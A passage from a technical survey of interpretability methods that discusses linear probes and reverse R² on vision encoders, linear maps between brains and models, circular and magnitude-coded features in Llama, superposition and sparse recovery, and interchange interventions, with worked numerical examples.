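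A large part of that gap came from the ridge penalty. The untrained encoders' features had 14 to 29 times less total variance than the trained ones', so a probe needed much larger weights on them, and the same penalty constrained it much more. When Kutluozen and colleagues tuned the penalty separately for each network, forward R² rose to 0.66 for the untrained DINOv3 and rose less, to 0.91, for the trained one. A comparison between two linear probes can therefore unintentionally measure, in part, the size of their weights.

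Reverse R² was 0.18 for the trained network and 0.02 for the untrained one. In the underwater scenes, it was 0.21 after training, or 35% of the maximum possible 0.61, compared with 5% before training. The variance that the targets could predict also lay closer to the main directions of the trained representation, with 90% of it in the first 17 principal components, compared with the first 55 to 59 in untrained versions.

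The table compares probe results for several encoders, averaged over the two styles and with tuned penalties. CLIP was trained on images with captions and ResNet-50 on labelled images. The last column gives the correlation between predicted and true positions when Kutluozen and colleagues fitted a probe in one style and tested it in the other.

| Representation | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Correlation in the other style |
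|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small, trained | 0.86 | 0.257 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| DINOv3 base, trained | 0.91 | 0.188 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| DINOv3 base, untrained | 0.66 | 0.023 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| DINOv3 large, trained | 0.91 | 0.169 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| CLIP, trained | 0.87 | 0.174 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| CLIP, untrained | 0.45 | 0.020 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50, trained | 0.93 | 0.325 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-50, untrained | 0.95 | 0.220 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
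| Raw pixels | 0.995 | 0.166 | 0.42 | Not reported |

The last row is the strongest reason not to take DINOv3's forward R² as evidence of learning. Kutluozen and colleagues shrank the pictures to 32 × 32 pixels and fitted the same regressions to the 3,072 colour values. A linear map from these pixels recovered the positions better than one from any of the encoders, probably because every figure moves within its own lane, so a weighted sum of the pixels in that lane can locate it. Under Li and colleagues' definition, these positions are not part of a *learned* world model, since an equally simple map recovers them from the input. The positions are harder to recover linearly from an untrained transformer than from the pixels, and training only partly reverses this.

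Reverse R² does not support the claim, because the pixels score about as high on it as DINOv3's overall vector for the picture. The test on the other drawing style might support it, since a weighted sum of pixels depends on the scene's colours and would probably fail when they change. In a version that averaged DINOv3's features over the parts of the picture, the correlation fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles for the trained network, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. Kutluozen and colleagues consider this result the strongest sign that training produced something beyond random features.

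The transferred probes were still poor in absolute terms. Even after rescaling to suit the new style, predictions from the trained network's overall vector had a forward R² of only 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other. An untrained CLIP also transferred almost as well as a trained one, and an untrained ResNet-50 transferred better. (Kutluozen and colleagues leave ResNet-50 out of their counts, because one of its normalisation steps relies on statistics that it would normally collect during training.)

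From the smallest of the three DINOv3 models to the largest, forward R² rises from 0.86 to 0.91 while reverse R² falls from 0.257 to 0.169. Positions are easier to read from the larger model but account for a smaller share of its variance, presumably because it represents more of everything else.

### When the untrained network scores higher

On three standard datasets of single-object images, reverse R² was often higher for the untrained encoder than for the trained one. The targets were properties such as position, size and colour.

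| Pictures and encoder | Forward R², trained | Forward R², untrained | Reverse R², trained | Reverse R², untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, DINOv3 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| dSprites, CLIP | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 3D Shapes, DINOv3 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| 3D Shapes, CLIP | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| MPI3D, DINOv3 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| MPI3D, CLIP | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

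When a picture shows one object on a plain background, the object's position, size and colour account for much of the variation in the pixels. For 3D Shapes, the raw pixels have a reverse R² of 0.84, so an untrained encoder can score highly if its representation stays close to the input. Most of the untrained encoders in the table also had nearly all their variance in a few directions, which puts the ceiling close to 1.

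Whether the trained or the untrained network scores higher can depend on how the targets are coded. On 3D Shapes, the trained DINOv3 scored 0.56 lower than the untrained one when cyclic properties such as angles were coded as points on a circle and categories were left out, but 0.08 higher when every property was coded as a plain index number. As with the Othello board, part of the result comes from the choice of labels. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that reverse R² is defined only for a fully specified set of targets and should not be used to score an encoder's quality.

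Results on photographs were closer to those on the drawn scenes. When the targets were 40 yes-or-no attributes of celebrities' faces, the trained DINOv3 had a forward R² of 0.39 and reached 28% of its ceiling. Untrained versions had a forward R² of 0.07 and reached 7% of theirs.

A low reverse R² shows that the chosen targets don't dominate the representation, but the network may still store or use them. Kutluozen and colleagues point out that targets also score low when they are stored along curved paths, in directions with little variance, or in superposition (where features share overlapping directions). They also don't expect a general-purpose encoder to score near 1, because it has to represent much more than one researcher's list of targets. I therefore think reverse R² is useful for describing how prominent a target is, but unsuitable as a pass mark for a probe.

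### Predicting brain recordings from image models

Reverse R² comes from neuroscience, where researchers have long fitted linear maps from image encoders to brain recordings. Most of this work concerns the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a region that primates use to recognise objects. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) describes the usual method. Researchers show the same pictures to an animal and a network, fit a ridge regression on 80% of the data to predict each recording site's response from the network's activations, and test it on the rest.

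The method is still standard. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) applies it to 162 models and recordings from two macaques that saw 22,248 pictures. Neurons respond a little differently each time an animal sees the same picture, so even a perfect model could not predict their responses exactly. In these recordings, this noise typically limited the highest possible correlation to 0.71 for one animal and 0.83 for the other.

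*Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* justifies a linear map in the usual way, by noting that the axes of the model's representation space may not line up with the brain's. The human brain has regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies or places, and some units in image networks have similar preferences. According to *Category selectivity observed in the human brain*, these units are neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the corresponding brain regions. A linear map can therefore do much more than line up axes, since it can assemble the response of a face region from units that do not prefer faces.

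This flexibility makes it hard to tell good models of the brain from bad ones. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine network designs on brain scans of people looking at 62 pictures of objects. All nine predicted the brain responses well after training, once the researchers had fitted a weighted combination of each network's features to the scans.

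Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, therefore also ran the regression in the other direction, from neurons in macaque IT to the units of image networks. They used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object and another 300 in styles such as outlines and drawings, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). Networks that explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses often contained units that the neurons could not predict. Regressions between the neurons of two monkeys worked about equally well in both directions.

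Muzellec and Kar conclude that the networks contain dimensions that IT does not. In a companion study, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), they found that the units best predicted from the neurons also better predicted which objects people and monkeys could tell apart. This link between reverse prediction and behaviour is useful evidence that doesn't rely on the regression alone.

### Are linear maps too strict or too permissive?

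Ivanova and colleagues argue that a linear map can be too strict and too permissive at once. It is too strict if the brain regions that receive a signal combine it nonlinearly, or if the measurement distorts the signal, as brain scans do when they record blood oxygen instead of the activity of neurons. It is too permissive if it relies on patterns that no neuron could use. For example, a linear map can recover the orientation of lines from scans of the visual cortex partly because each small volume of tissue in the scan has a slight overall orientation bias, which is distinct from the columns of cells that respond to orientation.

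Researchers have responded by trying both more flexible and stricter maps. *Quantifying the Brain Predictivity of Artificial Neural Networks With Nonlinear Response Mapping* (Anand, Sen and Roy, 2021) replaced the linear map with a small neural network. Other researchers matched individual units with individual neurons.

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose choosing the class of maps by experiment. They look for the strictest class that still predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible, then use it to compare animals with models. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) sets a similar standard, under which a model should be as close to a brain as brains are to one another.

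The experiments began with artificial "animals", copies of an image network that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. Each layer computed weighted sums and passed them through softplus, $\ln(1+e^x)$, a smooth approximation of ReLU. Linear maps between two copies worked very well on the weighted sums but only moderately well on the softplus outputs.

For example, if a pair of units is such that one copy's weighted sum is always the negative of the other's, the relation between the two sums is perfectly linear.

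| First copy's sum | First copy's output | Second copy's sum | Second copy's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 3 | 3.05 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 3.05 | −3 | 0.05 |

The outputs do not lie on a straight line. Between the first two rows, the second output falls by about 3.7 for each unit the first rises, but between the last two rows it falls by only about 0.27. To deal with this, Thobani and colleagues undo softplus, apply a linear map, and apply softplus again. This predicted other copies much better than a linear map alone did, and a seven-layer network trained on a million examples did not do substantially better. The new map was also better than both the linear map and the network at telling layers apart. They measured this by checking whether representations from the same layer in different copies were more alike than representations from different layers.

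The linear map was too strict here, but one specific nonlinear step fixed this, rather than a generally more powerful map. Matching individual units, which is stricter still, did worse than linear maps both at predicting responses and at telling layers apart. An approximate version of the softplus method gave the same ranking for predictions between 31 mice that had seen 118 visual stimuli. In human brain scans covering seven visual areas and 1,000 pictures, plain linear maps did best on both tests, perhaps because the scans are too coarse to show the effect of single neurons' nonlinearities. Even linear maps restricted to a few non-zero weights did worse. These results count against the common worry that linear maps are too permissive to distinguish one brain area from another.

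The worry is more justified when researchers compare models with one another. Linear maps from models to human brain scans barely separated the models, which included networks with and without units arranged on a simulated sheet of cortex. Linear maps from the scans to the models separated them strongly. The best matches were networks with a moderate pressure for neighbouring units to respond alike, which researchers had also picked out earlier by matching individual units. The problem therefore came less from using linear maps than from fitting them in only one direction.

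Noise complicates the comparison between the two directions. Suppose a neuron's response equals a model unit's activation plus random noise of the same variance. Each then explains 50% of the variance in the other. Researchers normally correct for noise in the quantity they predict, which raises the score from model to neuron to 100%. The model unit has no noise to correct for, so the score from neuron to model stays at 50%, even though the two match perfectly apart from the noise. Thobani and colleagues corrected only for noise in the predicted quantity and call noise in the predictors a major open problem. The symmetry between monkeys doesn't rule out noise as the cause of the asymmetry between models and neurons, because both sets of monkey recordings are noisy. Differences between models tested on the same neurons are more trustworthy, since the noise is the same for all of them.

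## Circular, magnitude-coded and overlapping features: what a linear probe misses

A linear probe fails on XOR, and on the colour of an Othello disc, because the target is a product of two quantities. It can also do poorly when a network stores a quantity along a curve, encodes the order of items in the size of their vectors, or represents more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. Researchers have cited all three as evidence against linear representations, but a linear map works much better for some of them than for others.

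### Days on a circle

Suppose a layer stores the day of the week as a point on a circle. Monday is day 0, and each later day is a seventh of a turn further on, so that

$$h = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{7}\right).$$

A linear probe recovers the cosine and the sine exactly, because they are the two coordinates. It can also pick out any single day. For day $k$, the weighted sum $\cos(2\pi k/7)\,h_1 + \sin(2\pi k/7)\,h_2$ equals 1 on that day, 0.62 on the days next to it and less on the others, so a threshold of 0.8 separates it from the rest. (Forward R² for this yes-or-no target is only 1/3, another case where accuracy and R² disagree.)

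The probe does much worse if the target is the day's number, from 0 to 6. The least-squares solution is $\hat{d} = 3 - h_1 - 2.08\,h_2$, which gives these predictions:

| Day | Number | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 2.00 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.75 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 1.20 |
| Thursday | 3 | 3.00 |
| Friday | 4 | 4.80 |
| Saturday | 5 | 5.25 |
| Sunday | 6 | 4.00 |

Forward R² is 0.66. The largest errors are on Sunday and Monday, which are neighbours on the circle but six apart in the numbering. R² falls slightly as the number of points on the circle grows, approaching $6/\pi^2$, or about 0.61.

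Cover's formula gives the number of yes-or-no labellings of the days that a linear probe can separate. With the constant term, the days are seven points in three dimensions, so the number is 44 out of 128 possible labellings. Apart from "every day" and "no day", these are the labellings in which the "yes" days are consecutive around the circle. A probe can therefore learn "weekend or not", but not "Monday, Wednesday or Friday".

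Changing the labels removes the problem, as with the Othello board, because the sine and cosine have a forward R² of 1. Kutluozen and colleagues warned that a curved feature can also get a low reverse R². Here the reverse R² is 1 with the sine and cosine as targets but only 0.33 with the day's number, even though this layer stores nothing except the day.

The circle rules out storage along a single direction. According to Geiger and colleagues, Engels and others showed that pretrained language models have irreducibly multi-dimensional linear features. For the weekdays, a cosine of 0.62 could mean Tuesday or Sunday, and only the sine tells them apart. But both coordinates lie in one plane, so a linear map can project a representation onto that plane without losing information about the day.

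If the linear representation hypothesis allows subspaces as well as single directions, a circle in a plane is a linear feature. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use the narrower version, with one direction per concept, and conclude that curves fall outside it. Their own model of a representation is a sum

$$h = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i),$$

where $S$ is the small set of concepts present in an input, and $f_i(m_i)$ is the point on concept $i$'s curve or surface that corresponds to its current value. They assume that each curve or surface lies in a subspace with few dimensions, apart from a constant shift. So their alternative to the hypothesis still gives each concept a linear subspace.

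### Circles and arithmetic in Llama

Curves of this kind are common in language models. Bhalla and colleagues wrote sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as an age, a temperature, a day or a colour. They then plotted the representations at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B along their main directions of variation. The weekdays formed a loop, and the colours formed a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. The values of open-ended numerical quantities lie along an open line, for which they cite Gurnee and others (2025).

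Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe the numbers in a language model as points on a helix. In its simplest form, a helix adds the number itself to the circle as a third coordinate:

$$h = \left(n,\ \cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right).$$

A linear probe can recover $n$ by copying the first coordinate. Models use several periods $T$ at once. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the circle with period 2 reduces to two points, one for even numbers and one for odd.

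In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by moving six steps around a circle of months. The model gets 82% of such questions about months right, 92% of those about weekdays and 97% of those about hours. The researchers used training to find linear subspaces whose contents they could swap between two questions with predictable results. For example, after they replace the month in "six months after October" with the one from "two months after April", the model should answer "October", which is six months after April.

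For months and weekdays, subspaces of eight dimensions worked best. At the last word of the question, just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, swapping the starting month or the number of steps had the right effect more than 95% of the time. Just after the feed-forward part, the success rate for swapping the month was about 80 percentage points lower, while swapping the answer worked almost every time. Layer 18 therefore seems to combine the two inputs. But the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that position until layers 22 to 25.

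Layer 18 instead contains an ordinary sum. For "six months after August", that sum is 14, because August is the eighth month. When Feucht and colleagues copied the answer subspace from a question about months into a plain addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never named a month. Copying from "six months after August" produced 14 rather than 2, although both correspond to February. For questions about months that the model had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", 63% of these copies still produced the correct sum. The model had often added correctly but failed to convert the result to a month.

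The sum itself has a circular form, with different periods. Feucht and colleagues fitted linear probes for the sine and cosine of the sum at every period from 1 to 150, and reliably recovered the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These periods suit decimal numbers rather than the 12 months or seven days. They could also steer the answers about months, weekdays and hours using the probes' directions from plain addition, but only by making the circles ten times larger than normal. They take this as a sign that these features alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

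All of these results come from linear probes and linear subspaces, but the addition itself is nonlinear. To add two angles on a circle, a network needs products such as

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

Llama's feed-forward layers multiply one function of the representation by another, so they are well suited to this addition. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons, that do the addition in all the tasks, with a separate group for each period.

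The circle of months is present at the word "August" across many layers, but the model does its arithmetic on a different set of circles. A researcher who fitted a probe only for the circle of months would have found it and might have wrongly concluded that the model computes with it.

### Steering along a curve

A straight line between two points on a curve leaves the curve, even if the curve lies in a linear subspace. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether this affects steering. They averaged Llama 3.1 8B's representations at layer 28 over all questions with the same answer, reduced the averages to 64 dimensions and fitted a smooth curve through them. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities for the same questions. Then they replaced the model's representation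 with points between one answer and another, along either the first curve or a straight line.

The table's first two numeric columns give the correlation between distances in representation space and distances along the curve of outputs. The last two show how far the steered outputs were from the model's normal outputs, so lower is better.

| Answers | Distance along the curve | Straight-line distance | Straying, curved path | Straying, straight path |
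|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On the curved path, the model's most likely answer moved from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. On the straight path, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle an unrelated word sometimes became more likely than any day.

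These jumps suggest that the real curve bends through more than two dimensions, or that later layers respond nonlinearly to a weak signal. A flat circle would not fully explain them. The midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday would be only 22% of the radius from the centre, so the signal for every day would be weak there. But points near the middle of the line would still lie in the direction of Tuesday and then Wednesday, so if later layers scored the days by direction alone, Tuesday and then Wednesday would score highest.

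Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards from a path along the curve of normal outputs, searching for representations that would produce it. The search used no information about the curve in representation space, yet the paths it found followed that curve better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. The model's behaviour therefore depends on the curve to some extent, though the match for ages is loose.

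The straight and curved paths have the same endpoints, so steering all the way along the straight line still changes Monday into Thursday. The curve matters at intermediate points, where a moderate steering strength puts the representation.

Sparse autoencoders have a related problem with curves. An autoencoder can use a few directions to represent the subspace that contains a curve, with the same few serving every point on it. Or it can cover the curve with many features, each active on a short stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders mix the two. Someone who inspects the features one at a time might see a feature for Monday and another for Tuesday, and never notice that the days form a loop. To find groups of features that represent the same curve, Bhalla and colleagues look for features that tend to occur together or to exclude each other.

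### Order stored as size

Csordás and others (2024) found a code that no choice of subspace can make linear. They trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and store information about it in a single vector. Geiger and colleagues describe the resulting representations as sums of vectors, where each vector's direction encodes a symbol and its order of magnitude encodes the symbol's position. Csordás and others called these "onion" representations.

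Take two symbols, A and B, with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and suppose that each position in a three-symbol sequence has a tenth of the size of the one before:

$$h = v_{s_1} + 0.1\,v_{s_2} + 0.01\,v_{s_3}.$$

The sequence ABA becomes (1.01, 0.10), with both As stored in the first coordinate. The two coordinates always add up to 1.11, so the second gives a linear probe no information beyond what the first provides.

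| Sequence | First coordinate |
|---|---|
| BBB | 0.00 |
| BBA | 0.01 |
| BAB | 0.10 |
| BAA | 0.11 |
| ABB | 1.00 |
| ABA | 1.01 |
| AAB | 1.10 |
| AAA | 1.11 |

A threshold of 0.5 on the coordinate identifies the first symbol, but no single threshold identifies the second, because it changes from B to A, back to B and then to A again as the coordinate grows. The best linear probe classifies six of the eight sequences correctly for the second symbol and five for the third. If all eight sequences are equally common, forward R² is 0.99 for the first symbol, 0.01 for the second and 0.0001 for the third.

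Larger weights do not help, because both symbols lie on the same line, so amplifying the second by ten also amplifies the first by ten. They would help if the second symbol had its own low-variance direction. Giving the symbols different sizes would not solve the problem either, because the R² values that a linear map can get from a single dimension for independent targets add up to at most 1.

A nonlinear procedure reads the sequence easily. It checks which coordinate is larger to find the first symbol, subtracts that symbol's vector, multiplies what is left by ten and repeats. For ABA, the first step finds A and leaves (0.01, 0.10), which becomes (0.1, 1). The second step finds B and leaves (0.1, 0), which becomes (1, 0), and the third finds A. This program is very short and about as simple as reading the digits of a decimal number, but no linear map can replace it.

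Interventions show the same difference. Adding $0.1(v_A - v_B)$ changes the second symbol from B to A, so a steering direction works if one already knows which symbol is there. Copying the second symbol from another sequence, as Feucht and colleagues copied months, does not work with any linear subspace, because all three symbols share one line and copying the line copies the whole sequence. One would have to decode both sequences, replace the second symbol and re-encode the result.

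To represent ten letters in a row, a linear code that gives every position its own subspace needs 250 dimensions (25 for each position, since the 26th letter can be the absence of the others), while an onion code needs no more than 26. But the onion code requires more precision. If the scale shrinks by a factor of ten at each position, the tenth letter is a billionth the size of the first, so a real network would need a smaller factor and would still be sensitive to noise in the later positions.

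### More features than dimensions

In superposition, every feature has its own direction, but there are more features than dimensions, so the directions overlap. If $x$ lists how strongly each feature is present and the columns of $W$ are the features' directions, the representation is $h = Wx$, which is linear in the features. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that a linear map may still be unable to recover the features from $h$.

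In the earlier two-dimensional example, with "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), a probe at right angles to "happy" read "cat" exactly. No linear probe can do this once a third feature, "outdoors", is added along (0.6, −0.8). The probe would have to be at right angles to both "happy" and "outdoors", and in two dimensions only the zero vector meets that condition.

Even the yes-or-no question of whether "cat" is present can be impossible for a linear probe. Suppose only one feature is present at a time, with a strength of 1 or 2:

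| Feature present | Representation | Reading along the "cat" direction |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, strength 1 | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
| Cat, strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2.0 |
| Happy, strength 2 | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2 |
| Outdoors, strength 2 | (1.2, −1.6) | 1.2 |

A strong "happy" produces a higher reading than a weak "cat". No other linear probe does better. Any linear score that is positive for both "cat" points is also positive at (1.2, 0), which lies between them. But (1.2, 0) is also halfway between the points for "happy" and "outdoors", so the score can't be negative for both.

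*Sparse recovery* solves this by assuming that few features are present. A common version finds the non-negative strengths that reproduce $h$ exactly and have the smallest total. For (1.2, 1.6), the only solution is "happy" at strength 2. For (1, 0), one solution is "cat" at strength 1, and another is "happy" and "outdoors" at 0.83 each, for a total of 1.67. The first total is smaller, so the method correctly gives "cat". The calculation is nonlinear because the selected set of features changes from one input to the next.

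The method can fail if this assumption is false. If "happy" and "outdoors" are both present at strength 1, the representation is (1.2, 0), and the method wrongly returns "cat" at 1.2. To guarantee a unique answer when up to $k$ features are present, every set of $2k$ directions has to be linearly independent. Otherwise, two different combinations could give the same representation. In two dimensions, at most two directions can be linearly independent, so a unique answer is guaranteed only when no more than one feature is present at a time.

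### How many features a linear probe can read

Real layers have thousands of dimensions, where overlaps between directions are usually small. If the directions are random and of length one, two of them typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, which is 1/64 in a layer of 4,096 dimensions. A probe along feature $i$'s own direction reads

$$w_i\cdot h = x_i + \sum_{j\ne i} x_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j),$$

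where the sum is the interference from other features. With 100 features present at strength 1, the overlaps are positive about as often as negative and mostly cancel, so the sum typically has a size of $\sqrt{100}/64$, or 0.16. For an unlucky combination in which all the overlaps have the same sign, it is about 100/64, or 1.56, which is more than the signal.

Two recent theoretical results differ because they treat unlucky combinations of features differently. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves nearly matching upper and lower bounds for reading features linearly, and finds that the number of dimensions must grow roughly with the square of $k$, the number of features present. Sparse recovery needs only linear growth in $k$. Linear probes can still read many features, since the total number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The features' directions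 don't have to be nearly orthogonal, and some arrangements reach the bound with highly correlated directions.

The quadratic growth comes from requiring the readout to work for every combination of active features. In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) requires it to work only with high probability for a given set of active features. About $k \log m$ dimensions are then enough for $m$ features, up to a constant that depends on the allowed error. Vompa argues that networks typically operate in this regime.

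Both growth rates follow from the estimate of interference. The worst case is $k/\sqrt{d}$, so keeping it below a given tolerance requires $d$ to grow with $k^2$. If only the typical case, $\sqrt{k/d}$, has to stay below that tolerance, $d$ needs to grow only with $k$, and the logarithm accounts for the many features that could each be misread by chance.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the gap between sparse and linear recovery with a million features, of which 100 are present at once. They say that sparse recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, so a typical layer of 4,096 dimensions is large enough for sparse recovery but far too small for linear recovery. Both figures assume that every unknown constant in the formulas equals 1. With a constant of 5, sparse recovery would need about 4,600 dimensions, more than the layer has. With the constants set to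 1, Vompa's formula gives about 1,400 dimensions for linear recovery in the typical case, well within the layer's size. The growth rates are solid, but without the constants they don't determine what a particular model can do.

With random directions in 4,096 dimensions and a threshold halfway between 0 and 1, interference would have to exceed 3.2 times its typical size to make an absent feature look present. This happens about 0.07% of the time, so a probe for a single feature would be right on 99.9% of inputs. But probes for all million features would raise about 700 false alarms on every input, though only 100 features are present. Getting below one false alarm per input would take about 9,000 dimensions.

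Linear probes may seem to work so well in practice because researchers usually test one concept at a time on a dataset where about half the examples contain it, and superposition does little harm there. The same probe could be almost useless for finding rare occurrences of the concept in ordinary text, since most of what it flagged would be false positives.

### New combinations of features

Interference also makes a probe depend on which features occurred together in its training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained probes on some pairs of features and tested them on a pair that never occurred in training. They report that a probe can be perfect on the training pairs and fail on the new one.

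The three features above are enough to produce this failure. Suppose the training data contain "cat" with "happy", at (1.6, 0.8), and "happy" with "outdoors", at (1.2, 0). The linear probe for "cat" whose boundary is as far as possible from both points has the score $0.4h_1 + 0.8h_2 - 0.88$, which is positive at the first point and negative at the second. The new pair, "cat" with "outdoors", is at (1.6, −0.8), where the score is −0.88, so the probe fails to detect "cat". Another linear probe, which tests whether $h_1$ is above 1.4, classifies all three pairs correctly, but nothing in the training data favours it. The failure comes from the choice of training examples as much as from the restriction to linear maps.

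Sparse autoencoders are nonlinear and assume that few features are present, but Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that they also fail on new combinations of features. An autoencoder computes the features' strengths in one pass through a fixed encoder, whereas classical sparse recovery solves a new optimisation problem for every input. The classical method recovered the features almost perfectly at every scale they tested when it was given the true directions, but not when it was given the autoencoder's directions. The autoencoders had learned substantially wrong directions, and a better way of computing the strengths could not make up for that. A classical method for learning the directions did better on small problems but also failed when the number of features became large.

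The evidence from real language models is weaker than the paper's title suggests. On Pythia 70M, a very small model, classical recovery with learned directions was the only label-free method that beat a linear probe on the raw activations. On Gemma 2 2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that the same method beat one common type of sparse autoencoder on all eight datasets, which shows less than beating linear probes would. They also cite earlier work in which linear probes did better than sparse autoencoders on unfamiliar data. In theory, sparse recovery is better than a linear probe if the directions are known, but nobody yet has a reliable way to learn them in a large model.

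### Is any variable in a pretrained language model stored non-linearly?

Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody knew of a pretrained large language model that realises a causal variable non-linearly. A causal variable is a quantity in an algorithm, such as the starting month, that one can change inside the network with the effect the algorithm predicts. They knew of the onion representations, but those come from small networks trained on a single task. They counted the circles found by Engels and others as linear features with several dimensions.

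*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has since cited the papers by Wurgaft, Feucht and Bhalla and their colleagues, along with older work, as growing evidence that models use representations that may go beyond the linear representation hypothesis. (Geiger is a co-author of all three papers.) The three papers show that a single direction is often not enough, but none of them contains a counterexample to the 2025 remark.

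Feucht and colleagues come closest to testing the remark directly, and their results support it. They could swap the starting month, the number of steps and the answer using only linear subspaces. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their curves inside a 64-dimensional linear subspace, and their straight and curved paths reach the same endpoints. Bhalla and colleagues build a linear subspace for each concept into their definition, but they say they are not claiming that networks satisfy that definition.

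However, it is easy to find a subspace that contains a variable with few possible values. Seven points span at most six dimensions, up to a constant shift, so the averages for the seven weekdays would fit into a six-dimensional subspace however the model arranged them. It is harder to find a subspace that also excludes other variables. Feucht and colleagues' swaps test for this, because the model has to combine the new month with the old number of steps. The model did so more than 95% of the time, whereas an onion code would fail the test.

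The best candidate for a non-linear variable may be the carry in two-digit addition, which is 1 when the last digits add up to more than 9. Llama 3.1 8B answers such problems with over 99% accuracy, yet a search restricted to rotations did not isolate the carry. Sutter and colleagues found that a slightly more flexible linear map seems to isolate it, but they judge this success spurious. Removing the two dimensions the map uses lowers addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They leave open whether the model stores the carry non-linearly.

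It is also possible that the model has no carry variable. Feucht and colleagues found that the same model adds numbers by combining angles at several periods. On the circle with a period of 100, 27 and 64 combine to give 91 directly, without a carry. If the model doesn't use this step from pen-and-paper addition, failing to find it tells us nothing about linearity.

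## Interventions through linear and non-linear maps

The experiments on months and carries in Llama changed the model's activations because a probe can't show that a network uses the information the probe reads. Suppose a layer stores the gender of a sentence's subject in a neuron with no connections to later layers. A linear probe could read the gender perfectly, but an intervention would reveal that the network doesn't use that neuron, because changing it would have no effect on the output.

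Interventions, like probes, usually need a fitted map. A variable rarely occupies a single neuron, so researchers have to learn new coordinates in which they can change that variable and nothing else. If the map to those coordinates is too powerful, it can produce the expected change in behaviour by itself.

### How the interchange test works

The test starts with an algorithm that the network might be running. In the task of the two circuits described earlier, the answer is yes if two pairs of objects both match or both differ. One algorithm for this checks whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair matches, and answers yes if the two results agree. The researcher picks one of the algorithm's variables, such as the left result, and one layer of the network, then takes two inputs, called the *base* and the *source*.

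| | Left pair matches | Right pair matches | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source | No | No | Yes |
| Base with the source's left result | No | Yes | No |

The algorithm outputs "yes" for both inputs, but "no" when it combines the source's left result with the base's right result. If the network runs this algorithm, copying only the left result from the source to the base should make the network output "no".

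To do this, the researcher needs an *alignment map* $\phi$, an invertible function that turns the layer's representation $h$ into new coordinates $z = \phi(h)$. If the first coordinate holds the left result, the new representation is

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\left(z_1^{\text{source}},\ z_2^{\text{base}},\ \dots,\ z_d^{\text{base}}\right).$$

The network's remaining layers then run on $h'$. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of trials in which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. (A variable can also occupy several coordinates, which the researcher swaps together.)

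The usual way to find $\phi$ is distributed alignment search, introduced by Geiger and others. Researchers freeze the network, choose how many coordinates the variable gets, and adjust $\phi$ by gradient descent until the swaps produce the algorithm's answers. They then measure accuracy on new pairs of inputs. The method originally allowed only rotations (with reflections), and earlier work swapped individual neurons. Like a probe, $\phi$ is trained on examples of the result it is supposed to demonstrate.

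### Any algorithm fits any network

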